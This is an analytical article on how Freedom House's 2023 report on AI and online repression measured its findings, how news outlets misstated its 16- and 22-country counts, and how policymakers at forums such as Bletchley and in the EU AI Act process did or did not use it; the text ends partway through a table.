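# How Freedom House's 2023 report on AI and repression was received and used

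## What the report said and how it reached its AI findings

*Freedom on the Net* is a yearly study of human rights online by Freedom House, a Washington nonprofit founded in 1941 that supports democracy around the world. It scores 70 countries for internet freedom, from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free). The 13th edition, *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 4 October 2023 and covers events from June 2022 to May 2023. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, became a mass consumer product during that period. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the report covers only about six months after the release.

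Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023) argued in the edition's main essay, also titled *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI had increased the "scale, speed, and efficiency" of digital repression. Allie Funk was Freedom House's research director for technology and democracy, Adrian Shahbaz its vice president of research and analysis, and Kian Vesteinsson a senior research analyst. They supported their argument with two figures. People had used generative AI to distort political or social information in at least 16 countries, and rules in at least 22 countries required or pushed platforms to use automated systems to remove content. Neither figure is the number of governments that used generative AI, though both are easy to mistake for it.

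### How Freedom House compiled the report

More than 85 analysts and advisers contributed. For each country, Freedom House recruited at least one researcher or organisation to write a report and propose scores on 21 questions, guided by nearly 100 subquestions. The questions fall into three groups: obstacles to access (up to 25 points), limits on content (35) and violations of users' rights (40). Contributors criticised and adjusted the draft scores at regional meetings. Freedom House staff then checked the facts and reviewed all the scores to make them comparable between countries. Freedom House rates a country "Free" if it scores 70 or more and "Not Free" if it scores below 40. In 2023 Iceland scored highest, with 94, and China lowest, with 9. Scores fell in 29 countries and rose in 20.

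Freedom House compiled the AI figures separately. According to its *Acknowledgements* (2023), staff identified several ways AI had worsened digital repression, then collected information on them across the 70 countries. They drew partly on the country reports and partly on outside work, including the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database (a public catalogue of harms involving AI), the research firm Graphika, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Freedom House's methodology chapter has no coding rule for either AI figure. It gives no standard of proof for deciding that a clip came from an AI tool, and no cutoff in hours for calling a removal deadline tight.

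Ten donors paid for the report. Three were companies (Google, Amazon and Verizon) and two were government departments (the Dutch foreign ministry and the US State Department, which gave through its bureau for democracy and human rights). The others were the Internet Society, the Hurford Foundation, the New York Community Trust, Lilly Endowment and the Dutch Postcode Lottery. Freedom House said it was committed to editorial independence and that donors "do not influence the organization's research priorities, report findings, or policy recommendations". Several of these donors had a stake in the subject. In the report, Freedom House criticised Google and Twitch, Amazon's video service, for laying off staff who worked on issues such as elections and content moderation. It also called the Biden administration a global leader for its action against commercial spyware.

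### What the two AI counts measure

The report counted 16 countries where, during the coverage period, someone used tools that generate images, text or audio "to distort information on political or social issues". In the key findings, Freedom House described the purposes as "to sow doubt, smear opponents, or influence public debate". The user could be a ministry, a candidate or an anonymous person. The wording does not require more than one case per country or a minimum audience size.

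The 22-country count covers laws, and mostly concerns an older kind of AI. Social media companies have long used machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, to find posts that break their rules. According to the key findings, at least 22 countries had legal frameworks that "mandate or incentivize" platforms' use of machine learning to take down "disfavored political, social, and religious speech". In the essay itself, Funk and colleagues explained that a law could require this explicitly or indirectly, by setting a tight deadline for removing banned material. They also described the targeted speech more cautiously, writing that the laws in "many countries", which may not mean all 22, banned expression that human rights standards should protect.

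India's Information Technology Rules explicitly require large platforms to use automated tools against broadly defined types of content, and against anything officials have already ordered removed. In early 2023 the authorities ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict access within India to a BBC documentary about communal violence in Gujarat during Narendra Modi's time as the state's chief minister. Under the rules, that order also obliged both companies to scan for and remove other posts that shared the film.

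Vietnamese regulations from August 2022 empowered the Ministry of Public Security to block platforms that failed to remove "toxic" content within a day of notice, and officials later explicitly demanded that companies use AI to remove it. Nigeria's code of practice, introduced in October 2022, gives platforms 48 hours after notice from a government agency, and the authors found it unclear how far the authorities had enforced the code since the February 2023 election. A company that receives few notices could meet a 48-hour deadline with human staff, so Nigeria is a much weaker example than India of a government forcing companies to automate removal. Venezuela's 2017 law against hatred sets a six-hour limit, but the authors did not mention it in their discussion of automated removal.

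The web version of the essay gives this count as 21 in its key findings and 22 in its body. The press release, Freedom House's *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023), also gives 22 but omits "or incentivize", so all 22 legal frameworks appear to "mandate" machine learning.

The report also described attempts to control chatbots but did not count the countries involved. In February 2023, Chinese regulators ordered the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT out of their services, and Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store. Chinese companies' chatbots refused to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

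Both AI figures are lower than most of the report's counts of conventional repression. Freedom House found that governments in 47 countries, double the number a decade earlier, paid or directed progovernment commentators to manipulate online discussion. Governments in 41 countries blocked websites with political, social or religious content, and in 55 countries people faced legal consequences for what they wrote online. The report gives no earlier values for the AI figures, so they cannot show a trend. They also happen to equal two unrelated totals, for network shutdowns and for blocked social media platforms.

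| What Freedom House counted | Countries, out of 70 | Column in the booklet's table of controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest, imprisonment or prolonged detention for online content | 55 | Yes |
| Progovernment commentators | 47 | Yes |
| Blocked websites | 41 | Yes |
| Physical attacks or killings over online activity | 41 | Yes |
| Blocked social media or communication platforms | 22 | Yes |
| Rules that require or push platforms to automate removal | 22 | No |
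| Deliberate disruption of internet or mobile networks | 16 | Yes |
| Generative AI used to distort political or social information | 16 | No |

### Who was behind the named cases

Venezuela is the clearest case linked to a government. In early 2023 its state media distributed videos in which AI-generated presenters on an invented English-language channel, House of News, spoke favourably of the country. The videos were made with a tool from Synthesia, which turns footage of paid actors into synthetic presenters. Freedom House's country report, *Venezuela*, adds that the channel bought advertising on YouTube, reportedly gathered hundreds of thousands of views there by late February, and also reached state television. President Nicolás Maduro answered criticism by calling the videos "popular intelligence". YouTube suspended the channel in March, along with four others in the same network.

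Freedom House first wrote that Synthesia itself had created the broadcast. On 21 November 2023 it corrected the web essay to say that clients had used Synthesia's tool, in what the company called a violation of its terms of service. The booklet still has the original wording. Graphika also linked Synthesia's technology to Wolf News, another invented channel, which carried videos favourable to the Chinese Communist Party for viewers in the United States.

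In May 2023, the Pakistani opposition politician Imran Khan, a former prime minister in conflict with the military-backed establishment, shared an AI-generated video of a woman facing riot police to suggest that Pakistani women stood with him against the army. In the United States, accounts affiliated with the campaigns of Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis, rivals for the Republican presidential nomination, shared videos with AI-generated content to damage the other candidate. One video placed three fabricated pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, who had led the federal response to COVID-19, next to three genuine photographs. In Kyrgyzstan, political parties hired people to post propaganda, and one group reportedly paid $350,000 for an AI-generated network of automated accounts that created 150 fake profiles a day.

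The report did not identify who made the fakes in the other cases. An AI-manipulated audio clip that spread during Nigeria's February 2023 elections seemed to capture an opposition presidential candidate planning to rig the vote. In the same month, a manipulated video showed President Biden making transphobic remarks. In Brazil, a deepfake, a realistic fabrication of something that never happened, circulated before the October 2022 run-off and showed a trusted news outlet reporting that Jair Bolsonaro led in a poll. In France, people shared an AI-manipulated image of police beating an elderly man during the March 2023 protests, often with comments against President Macron.

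These examples come from seven countries, or eight if China is counted for Wolf News. Only the Venezuelan and pro-Chinese videos have a stated connection with a ruling government or party, and the authors did not establish who commissioned either set. The count of 16 countries therefore does not measure the same thing as the count of 47 countries with progovernment commentators. The key findings give both numbers in one short paragraph under one heading, which encourages readers to compare them.

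Two more cases show how hard it is to decide what belongs in such a count. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, an official in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed leaked recordings of himself as machine-made, but independent researchers judged at least one authentic. In Ethiopia, state-affiliated media released audio that tied a militia to a killing. One organisation alleged that AI had altered the audio, and a fact-checking group then accused that organisation of being fake. Funk and colleagues used both cases to illustrate the liar's dividend, the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. They did not say whether either country was among the 16.

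### The authors' own caveats

Funk and colleagues thought the count of 16 was probably too low. Researchers, journalists and fact-checkers struggle to verify whether AI produced a given item, partly because many of the companies involved do not require labels, and it is just as hard to trace an item to its maker. Funk and colleagues also said real use might still be limited, because governments and their contractors need time to adopt a new technology and the early tools worked best in English. They did not discuss whether the count might be too high, which could happen if observers who cannot reliably identify AI content blamed AI for ordinary forgeries.

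Freedom House acknowledged that some of its cases were weak and that older methods persisted. The Wolf News videos were of poor quality and reached few people. Freedom House also wrote that generative AI may never entirely replace earlier forms of manipulation. Its example from Turkey's 2023 elections was a video spliced together from clips, which falsely showed a banned Kurdish militant group supporting the opposition candidate. President Erdoğan promoted the video as substantially true while apparently accepting that it might be doctored. Automated censorship also had limits. Mass protest overwhelmed Iran's technically advanced filtering system, and the authorities fell back on cutting off the internet.

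The headings suggest more than this evidence supports. The chapter is titled "Generative AI Supercharges Disinformation", but the key finding is that generative AI "threatens to supercharge" it. In a graphic inside the chapter, Freedom House wrote that the technology "is slowly beginning to enhance such distortion campaigns". Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023), an explainer published the day after the report, uses the milder phrase "risk supercharging". The graphic's wording fits the named cases best, because they are scattered and mostly small, and Freedom House gives no measurement of their effect on voters or opinion.

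### Country lists and scores

Readers can check Freedom House's totals for conventional repression against a table in the booklet. It has a row for each of the 70 countries and a column for each of nine "Key Internet Controls", with a coloured cell wherever at least one instance occurred. None of the columns is for AI. Neither the booklet nor the web essay lists the 16 or the 22 countries, so readers have only the examples in the text and graphics. Freedom House referred readers to a separate downloadable spreadsheet, "2023 Data for Essay and Graphics", for country-specific data and sources.

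AI use could affect a country's score only indirectly, because none of the 21 scored questions is about AI. One subquestion, on surveillance, mentions AI by name, and others cover technology that automates censorship and automated systems that amplify favoured narratives. Researchers weigh these points among many others before deciding on a score.

A well-known AI case might have little effect on a country's score, as Venezuela and Nigeria show. Venezuela's score for manipulation of online information stayed at 1 out of 4 after the House of News videos. Its score for the diversity and reliability of online information fell from 2 to 1, but Freedom House attributed the drop to the government's manipulation of the digital sphere in general. Nigeria's score rose by 3 points in the year of the fake audio clip, and Freedom House attributed the gain to fewer and less severe legal penalties for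 online activity.

The five largest declines were in Iran (5 points), the Philippines (4), and Belarus, Costa Rica and Nicaragua (3 each). Freedom House attributed them to shutdowns, blocked sites, prison terms and harassment, and did not mention generative AI in explaining them. Its press release nevertheless stated that innovations in AI had contributed to the 13th consecutive yearly decline in global internet freedom. That contribution cannot be isolated from the published scores. The explainer published the next day was more careful and included a section on traditional repression that "had little to do with AI".

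### Recommendations on AI regulation

Freedom House urged governments to build human rights principles, transparency and independent oversight into AI law, through independent audits, impact assessments, human alternatives to automated decisions, and a right to explanation and appeal. It asked the US government to complete a planned executive order with the protections in the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding White House principles, and asked Congress to turn such principles into binding law. It wanted the Federal Election Commission to ban parties and candidates from using AI-generated images to misrepresent candidates in advertising. It said the European Union's AI Act, then in final negotiation, should at minimum require labels on AI-generated media and fundamental rights impact assessments for risky uses. It also called for the Act to prohibit AI in facial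 recognition, predictive policing and real-time biometric identification. Freedom House said companies should mark AI-generated content with a cryptographic signature, invest in detection software, publish human rights assessments before launching AI services, and stop relying on automated removal without meaningful human review.

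## How news outlets reported the findings

Some journalists had the report before the public did. Gizmodo, a US technology site, described it as "shared with Gizmodo" in *Generative AI Is the Newest Tool in the Dictator's Handbook*. Funk and Vesteinsson also recorded a podcast interview with Justin Hendrix, editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy. They spoke on 29 September, the morning the US Supreme Court agreed to hear cases about Florida's and Texas's social media laws. Hendrix published the interview, *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression* (2023), on 4 October, the day the report was released.

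### One article in eight outlets

The most widely copied article was Rina Chandran's *AI supercharges disinformation and censorship, report warns*, written for Context, the news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. The foundation is the charitable arm of the company that owns the Reuters news agency. At least seven other outlets ran the same text, some with small edits. Daily Sabah, in Turkey, titled it *Report warns AI supercharging online disinformation, censorship* (2023) and credited Reuters instead of the foundation. The Star, in Malaysia, credited the foundation and used the headline *AI 'supercharges' online disinformation and censorship, report warns*. BusinessWorld, in the Philippines, used the same headline as The Star, and Eco-Business, in Singapore, kept Context's. The South China Morning Post, in Hong Kong, titled it *AI advances 'supercharge' online disinformation, censorship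 and surveillance*. MalaysiaNow (2023) ran the text on 4 October. The Taipei Times (2023) printed it on 14 October without updating the statement that the report had come out "on Wednesday", ten days earlier.

Eight of the news stories about the report are versions of one reporter's article, so they all rest on that reporter's reading of it. They also quote the same outside expert, Karen Rebelo of BOOM Live, a fact-checking organisation in Mumbai. She called generative AI a "force multiplier of misinformation" but added that political parties and their proxies were the biggest spreaders of false information in India, and that regulating AI was not in their interest.

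Local editors changed little, but one edit broadened a claim. Chandran had written that deepfakes were already appearing "from New Zealand to Turkey", and the version credited to Reuters in Daily Sabah changed this to "everywhere". The edit also removed the mention of Turkey, where Daily Sabah is published. The newspaper posted the story at 8:31 a.m. Washington time, about two hours before the launch event for Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2023* (2023). Chandran already had Rebelo's comments by then, so the foundation probably also had an early copy.

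News articles overlapped because many drew on the same press release. Woollacott's Forbes article, *Freedom On The Net Report Highlights Dangers Of AI* (2023), used the same quotations from Funk and from Freedom House's president, Michael Abramowitz, as Chandran's. Chandran also attributed the release's headline to Abramowitz. Reporters at Time (2023) and at VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, had new comments from Funk. VOA also asked the Chinese Embassy in Washington for a response, and a spokesperson replied that China's internet was "free, open and orderly".

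Democracy Digest (2023) then quoted Time and VOA in a post that also linked to the South China Morning Post's copy of the wire story. It also quoted an article that Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson had written for a publication called The Wire.

### Who used generative AI in the 16 countries?

Freedom House did not specify who had used generative AI to distort information in the 16 countries, but several outlets did. Besides Gizmodo, they included MIT Technology Review, the Washington Post in a 15 October editorial, and the Taipei Times in a staff-written story, *Taiwan leads Asia in Internet freedom* (Chin, 2023).

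| Source | Wording of the count | Who used the technology, on this wording |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | Tools "were utilized in at least 16 countries to distort information" | Not specified |
| Context and its reprints | Tools "were used in at least 16 countries to distort information" | Not specified |
| Time | Quotes the key findings: "utilized in at least 16 countries to sow doubt" | Not specified |
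| Chin | Used in at least 16 countries by "individuals, entities and governments" | Anyone, governments included |
| MIT Technology Review | "Political actors" used generative AI to gain control over the internet | Politicians, parties and governments |
| Gizmodo | "Political leaders in at least 16 countries" had "deployed deep fakes" | Political leaders |
| Washington Post | States were seizing on the technology | Governments |

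Unlike Gizmodo's wording, the neutral wording is accurate for every case in the report, including those whose maker nobody has identified. Khan was a political leader and shared the video of the woman facing riot police, but no one has shown that a leader produced or spread the fake audio in Nigeria, the fake poll report in Brazil or the image of police violence in France. Gizmodo also described the technology only as deepfakes, which leaves out AI-written text. It wrote that Trump and DeSantis had themselves used fabricated media against each other, whereas Freedom House attributed this to accounts affiliated with their campaigns.

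"Political actors" fits better because it includes campaigns and opposition parties, though it still excludes an anonymous person with no political role. MIT Technology Review made a larger change to the stated purpose. A campaign that fabricates a picture of its rival distorts public debate but does not gain control over the internet. The wording about control suits the censorship findings better, and attaching it to the count of 16 mixes two separate sets of evidence.

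The Post's introduction altered the claim most. It described states as seizing on the technology, so readers will naturally take the figure of 16 as a count of governments. But the report's named cases include only two sets of videos with a stated link to a ruling government or party. Gizmodo's headline has a similar problem, because it places generative AI in "the Dictator's Handbook" while the article opens with Khan, an opposition politician who was in prison when it was published.

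Chin's list of users is the most accurate expansion because it allows for private individuals. But on China, Chin went further than the report. Freedom House warned that AI tools influenced by state-controlled information "could serve as force multipliers for censorship", while Chin said China is already doing research intended to "weaponize" the technology for that purpose.

The report's authors, Funk and Vesteinsson, also used looser wording in their interview with Hendrix. Funk referred to "16 different examples in countries" and Vesteinsson to "16 examples". The published figure counts countries, and the United States alone supplied more than one example. When Hendrix asked for more of the cases, Vesteinsson described those in Nigeria, Pakistan and Brazil, so these three countries are among the 16. The wire story, Time, Gizmodo and Chin all gave the number without listing the countries.

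Chandran's wire story included Freedom House's caution that the figure was "likely an undercount", so republished copies included it too. Vesteinsson repeated the caution to Hendrix. Time, Gizmodo and Chin left it out, which makes the number look like a complete count.

### The 22-country count

Reporters also changed the censorship figure, partly because Freedom House's press release had shortened "mandate or incentivize" to "mandate". Gizmodo wrote of laws "mandating" that companies deploy AI, Context reported that companies "were required" to use automated systems, and Woollacott wrote that the laws "require" machine learning. Woollacott also described the laws' target as speech "that doesn't support national ideology". Nothing in Freedom House's finding corresponds to that phrase, and much of the speech these laws cover has nothing to do with an official ideology. India's rules, for example,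 extend to decency and morality.

Time's description of the laws left out automation, the distinctive part of the finding. It reported that laws in 22 countries, including India, Vietnam and Nigeria, require platforms to remove content considered unacceptable for political, social or religious reasons. Time presented this as an example of AI making censorship more efficient, but such laws could exist without any automation. It then quoted Funk, who called the platforms' standing duty in India to remove posts of the BBC documentary "censorship in perpetuity".

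Democracy Digest copied the key findings from Freedom House's website, including the stray figure of 21, while the news outlets gave 22.

### The claim that AI would soon produce 99% of online content

Chandran wrote in the wire story in Context that, "by some estimates", AI might soon produce at least 99% of everything online and overwhelm content moderation. The figure did not come from Freedom House. Chandran attributed it to "tech experts" without giving names or a date.

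The likely source of the figure is Hvitved (2022), *What If 99% of the Metaverse Is Made by AI?*, an article from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. Sofie Hvitved quoted a colleague, Timothy Shoup, who would bet on AI generating 99% to 99.9% of content by 2025 to 2030 if GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, "gets loose". She introduced the bet with a warning that any attempt to forecast a particular percentage would be "a futile exercise". If the figure began there, it had become a general estimate by the time it reached the wire story, without the GPT-3 scenario or Hvitved's warning.

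Editors then gave the estimate more prominence. The South China Morning Post put it in the two-point summary under its headline, directly below the count of 16 countries, and left out the reference to tech experts. A reader who read only the summary would reasonably credit both figures to Freedom House. The Star repeated the estimate in a photo caption.

Later measurements give the estimate little support. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported an analysis of 65,000 web addresses by Graphite, a search marketing firm. AI-generated articles had briefly outnumbered human-written ones, but by October 2025 the two were roughly equal. A similar forecast, which Axios attributed to a 2022 report by the European police agency Europol, had put AI's share of online content at 90% by 2026. In May 2026, Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported that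 the share of articles written mainly by AI had stayed near 50% for more than a year. These results do not test the 99% figure directly, because Graphite counted news articles, blog posts and listicles rather than "all information on the internet", and Shoup's dates run to 2030. But chatbots produce this kind of content most easily, and only about half of it was AI-written nearly three years after the wire story.

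### What happened to the older forms of repression

Freedom House reported in the second paragraph of its press release that a record 55 countries had legal penalties for online expression and a record 41 had blocked websites. Neither figure is in the wire story or in Gizmodo's article. Readers of the eight versions of Chandran's text learned that internet freedom had fallen for a 13th year and then read almost entirely about AI, which encourages them to infer that AI was the main cause.

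Other outlets kept more of the report's balance between AI and traditional repression. Time and Woollacott both gave the two totals, but only Time noted that they were records. VOA reported the 55 countries but not the count of 16. It opened by saying that AI was contributing to the decline but that "more traditional means of repression are to blame as well".

The outlets also differed on how much they blamed AI for the decline. Woollacott described it as "fueled by advances in AI", while Time called it "partially" a result of AI. When Time asked Funk what caused the decade-long trend, Funk named the wider decline of democracy and China's success in exporting its model of state control over the internet, and said that AI "has not replaced traditional forms of digital repression". Funk's answer explains the 13-year decline better than Woollacott's phrase, since most of those years came before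 ChatGPT.

Two of the outlets that had overstated who was using AI described its importance more carefully. The Post argued that AI mainly makes old kinds of repression easier, which is close to Freedom House's position. Near the end of its article, Gizmodo wrote that most of the manipulation Freedom House had found still relied on bots and paid trolls. Freedom House did not count manipulation campaigns by method, so "most" is Gizmodo's inference, but it is consistent with the report's statement that humans still do much of the work.

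The fullest discussion of these limits was in the interview with Hendrix. Funk recalled that mass protest had defeated automated filters and warned against letting AI become a distraction or the only focus. Vesteinsson said that locking up protesters is "a lot easier" than telling platforms how to adjust their algorithms during a crisis.

Funk also said AI had worsened repression for years, especially through surveillance, but that this was "not something we zoomed in on" in the 2023 edition. The wire story nevertheless opened with AI "enabling governments to increase censorship and surveillance". Readers could easily have taken increased surveillance for one of the edition's main findings, alongside disinformation and censorship. The claim about surveillance may well be true, and Freedom House made similar statements in the report and its publicity.

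### Local coverage

Local coverage often put national scores before AI. Mateo's *Internet freedom declined in Philippines* (2023), in the Philippine Star, began with the country's fall from 65 to 61 points, then covered 27 blocked websites and a law requiring people to register their SIM cards. AI came last, under its own subheading, and the story left out the count of 16 countries. BenarNews' *Internet freedom in Philippines deteriorated sharply in 2022* (2023) also opened with the national decline but turned to AI in its second paragraph, describing the "thrust" of the report as governments' growing use of AI for repression.

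In Taiwan, both Chin and Taiwan News led with the island's ranking. Taiwan News placed Taiwan "No. 1" in the survey, but the island was first only in its region. Chin correctly reported that it ranked sixth in the world.

RFE/RL's *Attacks On Free Expression Online 'Grew More Common' Around The World* (2023) opened with executions and prison sentences and first mentioned AI in the eighth paragraph. RFE/RL broadcasts to eastern Europe and Central Asia, among other regions, and its story highlighted the rankings of Georgia, Armenia, Serbia, Uzbekistan and Belarus. It included neither of the AI counts. RFE/RL, VOA and BenarNews all had US government funding, as did the Freedom House report, but the three outlets gave AI very different amounts of space.

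Freedom House had encouraged the local approach by issuing six regional press releases alongside the global one. In the Asia-Pacific release, it reported that China's score had fallen one point to 9, Myanmar's had fallen two points to 10, and Taiwan led the region with 78. Editors in the region could write a complete story from such figures without mentioning generative AI.

Not every local writer chose that angle. The head of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation began *Online freedoms* (2023), an opinion column in Dawn, by describing governments "silently using AI" to censor and repress their people. The column appeared on 14 October. The Taipei Times printed the wire story about AI the same day, having already run Chin's story about Taiwan's ranking.

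## Use by policymakers and digital rights groups

News coverage made the findings available to officials and campaigners, but it does not show that anyone used them. Here, a document is counted as citing the 2023 report if it names the report, links to it or lists it in its notes. A document that reaches the same conclusion without mentioning the report is counted only as sharing its argument. Showing that the report changed a decision requires both a policy that changed after the report came out and a record, such as a minister's statement or a note explaining an amendment, that connects the change with the report.

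A citation is weak evidence that the report influenced a writer, because writers often cite sources to support what they already believed. A shared argument is even weaker evidence if people were already making it before the report came out in October 2023.

### The Internet Governance Forum

A few days after publication, Freedom House presented the report to policymakers in a one-hour session at the Internet Governance Forum (2023), a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. Funk moderated. Emilie Pradichit spoke for the Manushya Foundation, a rights group that works in Southeast Asia, and Olga Kyryliuk for Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media. The government speaker was Guus van Zwoll, a cyber policy coordinator at the Dutch foreign ministry, which helped fund the report.

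Funk opened with the findings on surveillance, censorship and disinformation. The panel then spent much of its time on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of European Union rules to spread beyond the EU. Van Zwoll worried that a law could damage human rights when a country with a weaker rule of law adopted it. Dutch officials had therefore tried to make EU rules include strong transparency requirements and references to the guiding principles on business and human rights, so that a government copying the rules would copy these safeguards too. The officials also directly urged other governments to add human rights clauses to their laws.

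This method works only if governments copy the safeguards along with the powers, but Pradichit said governments in Southeast Asia claimed to be adopting global standards to win "diplomatic applause" while refusing to deal with human rights defenders. People in Thailand and Laos had gone to prison for posting criticism on Facebook. Kyryliuk wanted discussions with local groups to start before anyone drafted a law, which sometimes meant training the participants first.

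Audience members raised the same problem about three EU laws: the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms; the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest technology companies; and the AI Act. This complicates Freedom House's request for a stronger AI Act, because a stronger law could protect people in Europe while giving a less free government a respectable model for new powers over companies.

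The session cited the report, which was its subject, but Freedom House organised and moderated the session, and Funk was due to deliver the rapporteur's report at the end. The Dutch practices van Zwoll described were already under way, so the report cannot have caused them. The session's published recommendations were general. They were that democracies should model legislation that respects rights, and that the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, should include more civil society groups. The summary records no government commitment to do either.

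### The Bletchley summit

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, four weeks after Freedom House's report came out. It had announced in September that the summit would focus on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones then available. The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Freedom House, however, had argued in its report that existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, should not overshadow the harm AI was already doing.

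The summit's scope excluded much of what Freedom House had documented. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, the summit covered cutting-edge language models and specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, but not "low risk narrow systems" or general models below the frontier. The tool behind Venezuela's synthetic presenters would probably have been out of scope, as would many of the filters that platforms use to remove banned posts. Such filters pose little risk of contributing to a biological weapon but a greater risk of enabling political censorship.

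#### The preparatory papers and the Declaration

The UK government (2023) published the discussion paper on 25 October, three weeks after the report, and stated that the paper did not represent government policy. None of the paper's 279 notes cites Freedom House. The argument about present harms takes up part of one sentence, which cites a Scientific American article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. The paper covers some of the same subjects as Freedom House using other sources. Its notes on disinformation include research on how much money language models could save propagandists, and its notes on the liar's dividend list news stories about people who claimed in court that genuine recordings might be deepfakes.

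The UK government also released Annex A, a companion paper on future risks from the Government Office for Science. None of its 189 notes cites Freedom House either. Its long list of acknowledgements consists mainly of academics, AI companies and government departments, and includes no digital rights group. In one of the paper's five scenarios for 2030, misinformation stays "relatively contained" until the late 2020s, when highly autonomous AI agents cause more serious problems. Annex A stresses that the scenarios are not predictions, but this one treats misinformation as manageable, whereas Freedom House considered it urgent.

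Freedom House's concerns are more visible in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to. They called human rights, transparency, privacy and human oversight "critically important" issues that needed attention. They also noted "unforeseen risks" from AI's ability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content, although Freedom House had just published examples of both. But their joint agenda covered only frontier AI, and included disinformation as one of the risks that frontier systems might amplify.

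The Declaration does not mention censorship, surveillance or elections. Its supporters included China, India and Nigeria, all of which Freedom House had discussed in connection with AI and censorship, so explicit criticism of the practice would have been hard to agree on. The Declaration does not cite the report, but it cites no other research either, so the omission is little evidence of what the negotiators had read. The dates and the agenda are better evidence, because the government chose the frontier focus before the report appeared and did not change it afterwards.

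#### Civil society responses

Seven organisations and five individual experts who attended the summit issued a joint statement on its first day, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology as *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wrote that existing AI systems were already having "significant harmful impacts on people's rights and daily lives". They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing and stop relying on voluntary measures by companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that signed the statement, added an introduction to its own version, *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), criticising "narrowly focusing on 'frontier' models".

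This is close to Freedom House's argument, but the signatories did not cite the report, and Freedom House was not one of them. They also used different evidence. Their examples were software that affects workers' pay, automated decisions about benefits, biometric systems and medical imaging. Political disinformation fits under their brief phrase "informational harms", but they did not mention state censorship. They also pointed to a decade of evidence on existing systems, so their case did not depend on a report published the month before.

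Amnesty International made a similar argument just before the summit. Damini Satija, head of its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, said that "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" should not lead the discussion at the expense of people whom AI was already harming. Satija's main example, from Amnesty research published in 2021, was a discriminatory system that the Dutch tax authorities used to look for fraudulent child benefit claims.

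As the summit opened, ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, called on the host country, the UK, to roll back mass surveillance. It also criticised the policing minister for pressing police to double their use of retrospective facial recognition. Neither organisation named the 2023 report in its statement. Both were continuing their own work, and ARTICLE 19's complaint had little to do with the two AI counts.

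Luminate, an organisation that funds campaigns and lawsuits against the business model of large technology companies, cited the report in *Democracy, human rights and the UK's AI Safety Summit*, a briefing for journalists dated 1 November 2023. The briefing links to the report and quotes its phrase about sowing doubt and smearing opponents, but its text does not name Freedom House. It also changes the finding, stating that at least 16 countries "have deployed this technology", which wrongly suggests that the figure counts governments. Several news outlets had already made the same mistake.

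Within a month of publication, the campaigning organisation Luminate used the report's 16-country count to argue that protecting democracy was "the first test case for AI safety", with nearly 65 major elections due in 2024. It suggested that reporters ask what the summit had discussed about election safety. The briefing does not show that the count affected the summit, because Luminate addressed it to journalists and dated it the day the meeting began.

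### The Global Risks Report 2024

The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, also cited Freedom House's 2023 report, but only to support two sentences in the chapter on current risks in its *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024). The *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk for the following two years. It based this ranking on a survey of how severe respondents thought each risk was, not on Freedom House's AI findings.

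The passage cites the 2023 report in endnote 26 for the statement that people had been imprisoned for online speech in Belarus and Nicaragua and had died for it in Myanmar and Iran. These facts come from the report's general findings on free expression and do not concern AI. Endnote 22 cites the report for a broader claim, that growth in "tools that spread and control information" could make domestic disinformation more effective. This is closer to Freedom House's argument about AI, but the sentence does not mention AI or give a figure. The passage does not include the 16-country or 22-country count.

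The neighbouring endnotes, 23 and 27, cite other sources. Endnote 23 supports the statement that global internet freedom is in decline, which was the main general finding of the 2023 report. It cites two other indexes and the Myanmar page from Freedom House's 2022 edition, accessed on 19 October 2023, two weeks after the 2023 edition came out. Endnote 27, on the export of authoritarian digital norms, cites a US State Department report on China.

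The Forum's Global Risks Report also mentions the removal of links to the BBC documentary in India, one of Freedom House's main examples of censorship. It took the example from the Washington Post and the Economist Intelligence Unit, not from Freedom House, though it cites Freedom House elsewhere on the same page. Most of the Freedom House findings it cites are unrelated to AI. The report is also not a policy decision, since the Forum makes no laws.

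### The EU AI Act

The report had a better chance of influencing the AI Act, because negotiators were still working on the text when the report appeared. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and the European Parliament had adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023, two months after the report. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the law is dated 13 June 2024.

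Freedom House's requests were mostly for things that legislators had already drafted, at least in part.

| Freedom House's request, October 2023 | Earliest draft with a similar provision | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated media | Commission, 2021, for deepfakes | Labels for deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI output |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Parliament, June 2023 | A duty for public bodies and some companies using high-risk systems |
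| Ban on real-time biometric identification | Commission, 2021, for police in public places, with exceptions | The same, with detailed exceptions |
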